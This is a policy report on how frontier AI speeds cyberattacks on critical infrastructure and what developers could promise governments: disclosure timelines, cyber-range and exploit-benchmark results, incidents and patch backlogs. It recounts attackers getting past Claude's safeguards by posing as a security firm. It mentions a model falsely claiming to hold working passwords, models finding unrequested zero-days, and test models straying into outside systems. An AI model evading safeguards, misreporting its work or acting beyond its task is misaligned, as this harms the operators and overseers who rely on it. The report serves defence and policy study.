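# Hardening critical infrastructure against AI-enabled cyberattacks: what frontier AI developers could commit to governments

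## What is critical infrastructure, and what would an AI developer promise a government about it?

Critical infrastructure is the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, such as power grids, water treatment plants, hospitals, payment networks, and telephone and internet lines. These systems run on software, and nearly all software has flaws that an attacker could use to get in. The most capable AI models can now find such flaws on their own and write the code that exploits them. The few companies that train these models, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments have started to ask them for help with hardening, which means changing a system to make it harder to break into or to limit the damage from a break-in.

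### Which systems count, and who owns them

In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress wrote the definition of critical infrastructure that most US policy still uses. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy or public health. *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, an overview from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists 16 sectors. Besides the obvious ones, which are energy, water, health care, finance, communications and transport, the list includes dams, chemical plants, food and farming, emergency services and commercial buildings. Australian law has 11 sectors, according to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026).

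The US government has had trouble deciding which pumping stations or substations qualify. *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, describes how a federal database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City listed subway stations individually. A later, much stricter list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier, and CISA staff told government auditors that the exercise was of little use. A developer that offers to help critical infrastructure first would still have to agree with the government on which operators qualify.

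Private companies own much of American infrastructure, and public bodies such as town water departments run a good deal of the rest. The companies and public bodies that run critical infrastructure are called operators, and there are thousands of them. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal plans often depend on whether operators are willing and able to spend money on security and to report break-ins that may embarrass them.

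### Office computing and operational technology

A water utility has ordinary office computers for email, billing and records. It also has operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Security advice meant for office computers often doesn't work for operational technology.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why industrial control equipment is hard to update. Office equipment lasts three to five years. Control equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, so many plants run operating systems that suppliers no longer fix. Restarting an office computer takes minutes, but many industrial processes run continuously, and their owners have to plan a stop days or weeks ahead. Both the supplier and the operator have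 to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, and in some plants engineers must then certify the system again. The guide also puts safety before security, stating that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

Operators also face more mundane obstacles. Sometimes only one vendor can service a system, and an operator that installs another company's security product without that vendor's approval can lose the vendor's support. Older controllers may have no spare memory for encryption or logging, and some are a long drive away. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), but the 2023 edition remains the reference.

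Control systems used to have some protection because they were isolated and ran on their own unusual protocols and wiring. Cheap standard network equipment has replaced much of that, so an intruder who gets into the billing office's computers may now be able to reach the pump controls. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) survey how frontier AI changes risk in these settings, and write in *SoK* that much AI security research assumes offline trials and controlled test environments. Operators have short testing windows, old equipment and a process that has to keep running, so a tool that repairs code well in a laboratory may not work for them.

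### One flaw, from discovery to installation

In an invented example, a town's water utility controls its pumps with a program from a single supplier. The program includes a free open-source library that reads messages from sensors. The library never checks whether a message's declared length is correct, so a message with a false length overwrites memory it shouldn't. This mistake is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. It is also a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it.

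A frontier developer uses its model to scan the library's code. The model flags the missing check and then builds a message that lets the sender start and stop pumps. That message is an exploit, meaning working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or cause damage. On day 0, a security researcher at the company confirms the finding and writes privately to the volunteers who maintain the library.

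In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes only after allowing time for a fix. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company labels reports that originated with AI, includes a candidate fix when it has one, and tries to agree on a pace before sending a large batch to a single project. If the maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic refers the report to an outside coordinator. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Once CERT/CC accepts a case, its staff try to contact the software's supplier, help develop and test a fix if necessary, and help warn other suppliers that use the same code.

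On day 25 the volunteers release a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, which explains the company's public tally of its findings, calls a flaw at this stage "patched upstream". The pumps are still as open to attack as before, because a patch protects a system only once somebody has installed it there. The supplier takes until day 60 to build the corrected library into its pump program and test the result. The utility's engineers then try the update on a spare controller, wait for the next planned stop, and install it on day 140.

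The exposure window is the time during which an exploit exists and a given system is still unpatched. Here it opened when the developer's model built its exploit, and it closes on day 140. The danger depends on when an attacker also got an exploit. The dates are made up, and a well-staffed utility with a cooperative supplier could close the window much sooner. The utility could also harden its systems in the meantime, for instance by cutting the link between the pump program and the office network.

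### How long a finder keeps quiet

Finders set deadlines because a maintainer without one may put off the repair indefinitely. For years the usual deadline was 90 days. In November 2026, two of the most prominent finders decided that this was too long. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, announced its change in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026). Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day deadline, whether or not a patch exists.

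| Who publishes | Days from report to publication | Extra wait once a patch is out |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, per Silvanovich | 90 now; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None (30 days under the old policy) |
| Anthropic, for reports made before 2027 | 90 | 45 days |
| Anthropic, for reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days |
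| CERT/CC | 45 | None |

Attackers who are already using a flaw change the timetable. Anthropic then aims for seven days.

Both companies give AI as the reason. If one model can find a bug, another probably can, and Anthropic reports that different finders now discover the same flaw more often. Secrecy therefore protects users for less time than it used to. The companies disagree about whether to delay publishing a flaw's details after releasing a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still withholds them for 30 days to give users time to install the fix. Silvanovich is probably right about skilled attackers with good models, but the delay may still help against lazier attackers who would copy published instructions, and that protection is worthwhile for a utility.

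Neither policy fits the invented water plant, which would install the patch on day 140. The full details would come out on day 55 under Anthropic's 2027 rules and on day 90 under Project Zero's present rule. Anthropic partly allows for such delays. It names critical infrastructure as a case where a repair may take longer than 30 or 45 days, promises to agree on a schedule with the supplier, and may extend the wait after a patch when installation is unusually complex. Project Zero removed most of its special cases, but it shortened its deadline in steps after suppliers warned that some of them might stop trying to meet an impossible date.

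### Why governments ask the developers

In the invented case, the utility can install a patch but not write one. The supplier can change its product but did not know it had to. The volunteers can fix the library in their spare time. The developer has the model that found the problem and could use it to check thousands of other libraries next week.

That imbalance is the main reason for governments to approach developers. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety and security body, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A minister can meet with all six companies at once, but not with every water district and rural hospital. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Forum's director, expresses concern about these smaller operators. Those with thin defences were often not worth a skilled attacker's effort, but that may change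 as AI automates more of the work.

The argument holds only while a few companies have the capability, and that may not last. Meserole warns of rivals who train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, which copies the abilities but not the safeguards. If the result is an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters and the developer cannot withdraw access, so the leading companies can offer governments mostly a head start.

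Several public bodies deal with developers or operators:

- CISA coordinates the protection of the 16 US sectors and gives operators free security services. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework under which government and operators had held confidential talks, and the Congressional Research Service described a replacement as still under consideration in early 2026.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the US government's most sensitive networks.
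- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of what their models can do in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Its current name, as on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, follows President Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes.
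- The UK's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, studies the risks of advanced AI for governments and tests ways to reduce them.

A developer that hands a government its most sensitive findings will care who reads them. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026) that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

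### What a developer could offer

Only a developer can offer access to its models. Trusted access gives vetted defenders model capabilities that the company withholds from the public. The main examples are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Pre-release access lets a government body test or use a model before release. In the United States, the relevant term is "covered frontier model", which an executive order of 2 June 2026 uses for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

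Repair means finding flaws, writing patches and testing them. Anthropic already does some of this for free. Maintainers of important open-source projects can apply to have their code scanned periodically with the company's strongest models. When several companies do this work at once, they will find many of the same flaws. That is why there is interest in a clearinghouse, a body that collects findings, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and coordinates the repairs.

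A developer also has unique information because it can see how attackers try to use its models. The Forum's members warn each other about threats and worrying capabilities under a voluntary agreement, and many developers have separate voluntary channels to the US government. Meserole would rather strengthen these arrangements than build new institutions. That may well be quicker, but he speaks for a body that the industry supports, and voluntary channels suit its members.

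A developer could also promise money and staff. The Forum has put more than $10 million into AI security research and testing, and Anthropic gives eligible open-source contributors six months of its Claude Ultra subscription, but neither effort places engineers at facilities such as pumping stations. A developer could pay for those engineers or lend its own.

### The forms a promise can take

The same offer can be worth more or less depending on how the company makes it. A public pledge, such as Anthropic's disclosure policy, is the least binding form. In it, Anthropic says what it will "aim" to do and reserves the right to adjust deadlines. In November 2026 it rewrote the main deadlines without needing any government's agreement, though the new ones may well be better.

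A change in government policy can alter a developer's agreement with an agency as easily as a decision by the developer can. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements under which its AI centre would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These built on earlier partnerships that the two sides had renegotiated to reflect new instructions from the commerce secretary.

A voluntary framework offers the same terms to every developer that chooses to join. The White House finished one for model testing in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month, so outsiders could not hold companies to its terms.

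A contract is a firmer commitment because a government that pays for scanning or repair can specify the work, the deadline and what happens if the company misses it. However, the company's duty normally ends with the contract.

A statute applies even to companies that would rather not sign an agreement. Many infrastructure operators are already bound by one. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, as Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe it, requires operators to register assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk management programme. The UK and the EU have comparable rules. A legislature could likewise impose duties on AI developers, such as reporting a dangerous flaw within a fixed time or giving a public body access to a model before release.

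## How much does frontier AI speed up attacks on critical systems?

AI has made it much faster and cheaper to break into a computer network and spread through it. On one simulated company network, the best model tested typically needed about 15 hours and less than $200 for work that can take human experts days or weeks. There is much less evidence that AI speeds up the last part of an attack on a water plant or power grid, when the intruder takes over control equipment and causes physical harm. Criminals and governments also use AI in real attacks, including on energy companies, but in the cases described below they mostly stole data, extorted money or prepared for later attacks.

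### From reconnaissance to physical damage

AI helps a great deal with some stages of an attack and less with others. To stop the pumps at the hypothetical water utility, an attacker first has to do reconnaissance, which means learning which systems the utility runs and which of them are reachable from the internet. The attacker then breaks into one of those systems and moves from there to more important computers. Finally, the attacker has to get from the office network to the equipment that controls the pumps and make it do something harmful.

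Reconnaissance was already easy, because anyone can use scanning services that list internet-connected devices. AI mostly adds scale. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president of Google's threat intelligence group, told a US House subcommittee about a suspected Chinese group that attacked Asian technology firms with an AI agent, a program that chooses its own next steps (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). The agent mapped its targets and switched between tools with little supervision. One person can probe many organisations this way, but an agent can't easily find a pump controller that its owner has taken off the internet.

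AI has done more to change how attackers get in. Exploits are the most common way in among the intrusions Google observes, and writing one used to take rare skill. Models can now find unknown flaws and write exploits for them. They also help attackers exploit newly published flaws before operators install the patches. Some equipment still has its factory password, though, and an attacker who finds it can log in without an exploit or AI.

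Moving through a network takes dozens of steps across many machines, so it used to take experienced people a long time. An AI agent can work through the night, and an attacker can run copies of it against several victims. But security software and staff could notice the attack at each step, and AI has improved more slowly at hiding than at finding and exploiting flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the model that OpenAI announced in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

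John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, believes that the obscurity of control equipment no longer protects it much, because an attacker can have an AI agent learn the system. CBINEWS, a Chinese trade publication, reported his view in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), its account of the summer's security conferences. Some tests support him. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, covers a report in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use, and Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported on further research in October. However, if the control network really has no connection to the office network, a remote attacker can't reach it, even with AI, unless somebody carries the attack inside.

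Much less is known about the final stage. An attacker who understands a type of controller may still not know which tank a particular pump fills, how long the town can manage without it, which alarms will sound, or whether a mechanical valve will relieve the pressure regardless of the software. An AI could learn some of this from stolen drawings and manuals. It would have trouble rehearsing the attack, because a mistake on the live plant may alert the staff, who may be able to run the pumps by hand. Switching something off takes much less of this knowledge than causing lasting damage, so AI will probably enable more attackers to cause short outages before it enables more of them to cause destruction.

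### Simulated attacks on whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. It gives a model a starting point and a goal, then lets it work without human help. AISI built its ranges because tests of single skills, even hard ones, don't show whether a model can sustain a long attack.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A second AISI range, the seven-step Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. According to The Decoder, the model initially got stuck in that range's office network and didn't reach the controls. In a later round it completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability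 is speeding past earlier projections*.

Those scores date from the spring, and newer models are considerably stronger. AISI's newer, harder ranges simulate company networks, so Cooling Tower is still its most direct test of an attack on a plant. Three successes in ten attempts show that a model can get from an office network to simulated controls. They are weak evidence of how often today's models would succeed, or of how a model would do against a real plant, which would differ from the simulation.

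The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power plant. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The network has separate zones for office work, administration and research. It signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on its machines monitors for malicious activity. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weak path for the model to find. The model starts with a connection to the network but no account, and must gain administrative control of the research zone.

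AISI published its results for the Zero Energy cyber range on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI had expected the range to hold for a lot longer, its chief executive wrote.

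The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- Nobody was defending the network. The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to its alarms.
- AISI had switched off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
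- A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weaker evidence about entry than about movement.
- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so a member of the public using the same model would meet refusals.

Other limits of the test may make the models look weaker than they are. AISI says that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. It also didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. Real networks also tend to have forgotten machines and old accounts, which the simulated company lacked.

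Irregular's conclusion about GPT-6 Astra sounds more reassuring, because the model's successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets". This may not contradict AISI's findings, since each tester defines "hardened" for itself. A strong, actively monitored network can probably still keep these models out for some time, but good configuration alone may not be enough.

### Turning a flaw into an exploit

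Exploit benchmarks test a narrower skill. The tester supplies a real flaw, and the model has to turn it into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. It measures 16 separate capabilities, according to Anthropic, and in its highest tier the attacker can run any command. *ExploitGym* has 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. It also varies the protections around each flaw to measure how much they help.

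| Benchmark | Spring 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws | Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21, GPT-5.5 on 2 | 100% |
| OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench, 20 flaws from June to August 2026 | Did not exist | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%) | 42.4% |

The spring figures for ExploitBench come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* and include runs with occasional human hints. Mythos Preview did almost as well without hints. The perfect score in September comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and OpenAI's other two scores come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran the September tests itself, perhaps with different settings, so the increase between the columns is approximate.

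OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench because it suspected that the model had seen the older flaws or their solutions during training (contamination). The model scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on the new one. The drop is a good reason to be cautious about the perfect score, although the newer flaws may also have been harder. A score of 39.0% is still high for serious browser flaws from the past three months, and during that test the model also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it for. In a separate expert assessment, it built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when the browser opened a web file.

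OpenAI therefore rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. A model qualifies if it can write working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI said its results on Zero Energy support the rating for both Astra models.

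These benchmarks apply more directly to a utility's office computers than to the controllers that run its pumps. Office staff use browsers, and a browser exploit could give an attacker a foothold in the network. A model that can exploit V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, may or may not do as well against a 15-year-old controller. The controller probably has weaker protections, but the model will have been trained on much less of its code.

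### Attacks that have happened

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The attackers got round the safeguards partly by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. The AI was unreliable and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Even so, the campaign showed that state-sponsored attackers were willing to hand most of an operation to a commercial model a year before the models that solved Zero Energy.

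In testimony in June 2026, Joyce reported the first confirmed case Google had seen of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google worked with the software's supplier to fix the flaw before they could. Joyce also expected that other AI-developed zero-days were already in use and inferred that states were working on them, but these were judgements rather than counts of cases. Google did observe a North Korean group, APT45, sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits. The group built up a larger stock of exploits than it could practically have managed by hand.

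In July 2026, attackers built a system from open-source AI agents and used it to launch 12 waves of attacks, according to CBINEWS, which was relaying other outlets' reporting. Up to eight agents worked at a time, each on a separate job. The attackers broke into government websites and email, a nuclear safety regulator, technology suppliers and at least seven energy companies, and stole data and login details as they spread. If the account is right, they did this without a restricted frontier model. CBINEWS does not report that they reached control equipment.

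A US government warning the next month did concern such equipment. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers, which the energy, water and farming industries use to run pumps and monitor processes. The scripts were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies called this "an active threat", but they described reconnaissance and the development of attack capabilities, using known flaws.

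AI-enabled attacks on hospitals have mostly been extortion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand payment. Meserole cites the same report as evidence that relatively unskilled criminals could already use AI to make money from cybercrime, including by selling ransomware that AI had written for them.

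Some attacks are less clearly connected to AI than headlines suggest. In 2026, a series of intrusions affected the water systems of dozens of small American towns. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) linked a wave of attacks on utilities to AI, but CBINEWS had reported a week earlier that there was no evidence of AI use in the water intrusions. Most victims had connected their controllers directly to the internet with default or weak passwords. Anthropic has also disclosed that models under test accidentally got into outside systems, but no attacker was directing them.

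### What carries over to a real plant

The lack of defenders on AISI's ranges matters a great deal for a large power company or bank, where staff watch the network around the clock and may cut off an agent within minutes of an alarm. An undefended range is fairly realistic for small operators, such as a rural water district where nobody may read the alarms over a weekend, or a clinic with a single part-time technician. Many small operators are also less well protected than the company in Zero Energy.

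The need for plant-specific knowledge limits states and criminals to different degrees. A state can hire engineers, steal blueprints and wait for years, and it may want access that it can use in a later crisis. It also has to consider retaliation. AI saves a state staff time and lets it run more operations at once, but strong states could already attack infrastructure without it. Most criminals want money quickly. They can often extort a hospital by locking its office computers and stealing patient records, without touching medical equipment. The need for plant-specific knowledge therefore protects hospitals from criminals less than it protects dams.

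AI probably changes the economics of crime more than those of espionage. If a break-in takes little human time and a few hundred dollars of computing, many of the small operators that Meserole worried about become worth attacking. Hultquist expects groups a tier below the leading states to gain tools that only those states used to have. Meserole notes, though, that it is still unclear which attackers will benefit most.

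### The case for doubt

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examined the argument that Anthropic had exaggerated. Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, but GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe had followed that model's launch. Sceptics could add that attackers often succeed with old methods. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, told reporters that the water attacks used controller flaws that people had known about for years and never fixed. AI did not create those flaws, and a town could fix many of them without it.

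Meserole objected to the alarm on different grounds, telling Congress that the spring models continued a trend rather than making a sudden leap. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% a year later. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%.

AISI's figures suggest that AI has improved at hacking faster than expected. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Meserole may still be right that nobody should have been surprised, but a rapid trend is as dangerous as a sudden leap for a utility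 that is slow to adapt.

The sceptics are mostly right about the water attacks, so changing default passwords may protect a small town better than any scan by a frontier model. The absence of a catastrophe after one launch is weaker evidence for their view, because public models refuse many harmful requests, careful attackers take months to prepare, and victims often can't tell whether an intruder used AI. Models have also become more capable since then. AISI's strongest spring result was on a weakly defended network, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra was successfully attacking a well-configured one every time.

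Safeguards have improved, but they still miss some harmful requests. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with prompts designed to get around its limits, the model refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further layers of monitoring for requests the model doesn't refuse.

### When open-weight models catch up

Those safeguards don't apply to open-weight models, because users can remove the models' refusals and run them on their own machines. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

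The newest comparison fits that estimate. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. On one range, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but there were too few attempts for the difference to be meaningful. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

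Kimi didn't refuse any of AISI's tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify or trick it. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Joyce warned that attackers also get results from less capable models by wrapping them in purpose-built software. Researchers at the University of Toronto used an open-weight model from 2025 to make a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that found known flaws in a test network and adapted its behaviour as it moved. Inglis worries more about models that are already widely available than about frontier ones.

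If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. This forecast rests on only two or three data points, and a new restriction or a change of strategy in China could delay these dates. But the hypothetical water utility took 140 days, more than four months, to install a patch after a frontier model had found the flaw, and by then anyone might be able to download a model that could find it too.

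## Why does finding flaws faster not make infrastructure safer by itself?

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and an operator installs it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the steps that follow. People still have to confirm that the flaw is real, check that the fix breaks nothing else, release it, and install it on machines that may be running a town's water supply. Attackers with similar models can find the same flaw in the meantime, or work it out from the patch.

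### What happened to 23,019 suspected flaws

The best-documented example is Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects in the first half of 2026. It used Claude Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected organisations at the time. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By then, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had carefully checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

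Anthropic used the 62.4% to estimate how many serious flaws the model had found in total. Multiplying 6,202 by 0.624 gives about 3,870, which Anthropic describes as nearly 3,900. This assumes that the unchecked findings are serious flaws as often as the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the true number is lower.

Far fewer flaws had been reported to anyone who could fix them. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched, so the true average is probably longer.

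Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its disclosure policy allowed. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to look for the patches itself. Maintainers also had too much to do, as they were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The November totals from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) help to test the first reason. They cover flaws of every severity, so they should be compared with the all-severity count from May, quoted in a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026).

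| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

By November, the 90 days had long passed for everything in the May column. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that first batch, they would cover only 39% of it. So most of the spring's flaws probably still had no known patch more than five months later. The true share patched could be somewhat higher, because maintainers fix some flaws quietly and Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates. Maintainers also decide that some real bugs aren't worth fixing.

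The backlog of findings waiting to be reported to maintainers has grown too. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it has lacked the capacity to report. It had sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the outside check, so the maintainers have to weed out any false alarms themselves.

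The patch count may include flaws that other people found first. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that several patches in Anthropic's public ledger seemed to be older than Anthropic's reports of the flaws.

### Why repairs fall behind

Maintainers leave most flaws reported in bulk unfixed, and AI has made this problem bigger. Thapa and colleagues found that even before language models, maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported to them in bulk.

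Companies that repair their own products do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Google's Chrome team took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws reported as found by an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports generally in 2026. These teams have paid staff who know the code and can ship a new version themselves.

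Commercial suppliers also seem to be keeping up so far. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to suppliers, gives them 120 days to fix a flaw. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Thapa and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. This is decent evidence against a general collapse in repair, but the median covers only flaws that suppliers fixed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) also raises the possibility that the shortage of repair capacity mainly affects flaws that nobody has disclosed yet.

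A shortage of that kind can appear suddenly. A team that can fix ten flaws a week keeps up if eight arrive each week. If AI raises the number to fifteen, the backlog grows by five a week and reaches 260 after a year. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this mathematically and adds that overloaded teams get worse at identifying urgent flaws. In the model, faster discovery isn't enough as a defence unless repair capacity grows or there are fewer ways to attack the system. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but Anthropic's backlog looks much like the one the model describes.

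The flaws in the backlog were all in the software already. The backlog is dangerous because attackers can find these flaws too, and because the few that would let someone into a power company are hard to spot among thousands of others.

AI can write patches as well as find flaws, but *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that writing the patch is rarely the part that takes the most effort. Many of the companies with early access to Mythos Preview were using AI to write patches by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and *After Cheap Discovery* cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. Someone still has to work out what else the change might break, adapt it to older versions that customers still use, schedule a release and wait for customers to upgrade. The article offers its view of where the effort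 goes as a claim for others to test, and AI could probably speed up some of these steps, especially testing the patch.

Operators are slow to install patches. CISA lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which ought to be the most urgent to fix. *After Cheap Discovery* reports that 60 to 70% of these are still open after seven days, in well-run and badly run organisations alike. According to CPO Magazine, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches put the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The report's data end in October 2025, so operators were falling behind before the 2026 models arrived.

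### How long a system stays exposed

A made-up example shows how the length of the exposure window depends on both attackers and operators.

Suppose a supplier releases a patch on day 0, and operators install it evenly over the next 180 days. Attackers get a working exploit on day 30. One-sixth of the devices already have the patch by then and are never exposed. The other five-sixths stay exposed for 0 to 150 days, or 75 days on average. The average over all devices is therefore five-sixths of 75, or 62.5 days.

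If updating takes T days and the exploit arrives E days after the patch, the general formula is:

**average exposure = (T − E)² / 2T**

The share of devices without the patch when the exploit arrives is (T − E)/T, and those devices wait another (T − E)/2 days on average. Multiplying the two gives the formula.

| Updating time (T) | Exploit arrives (E) | Still unpatched on that day | Average exposure |
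|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Day 30 | 83% | 62.5 days |
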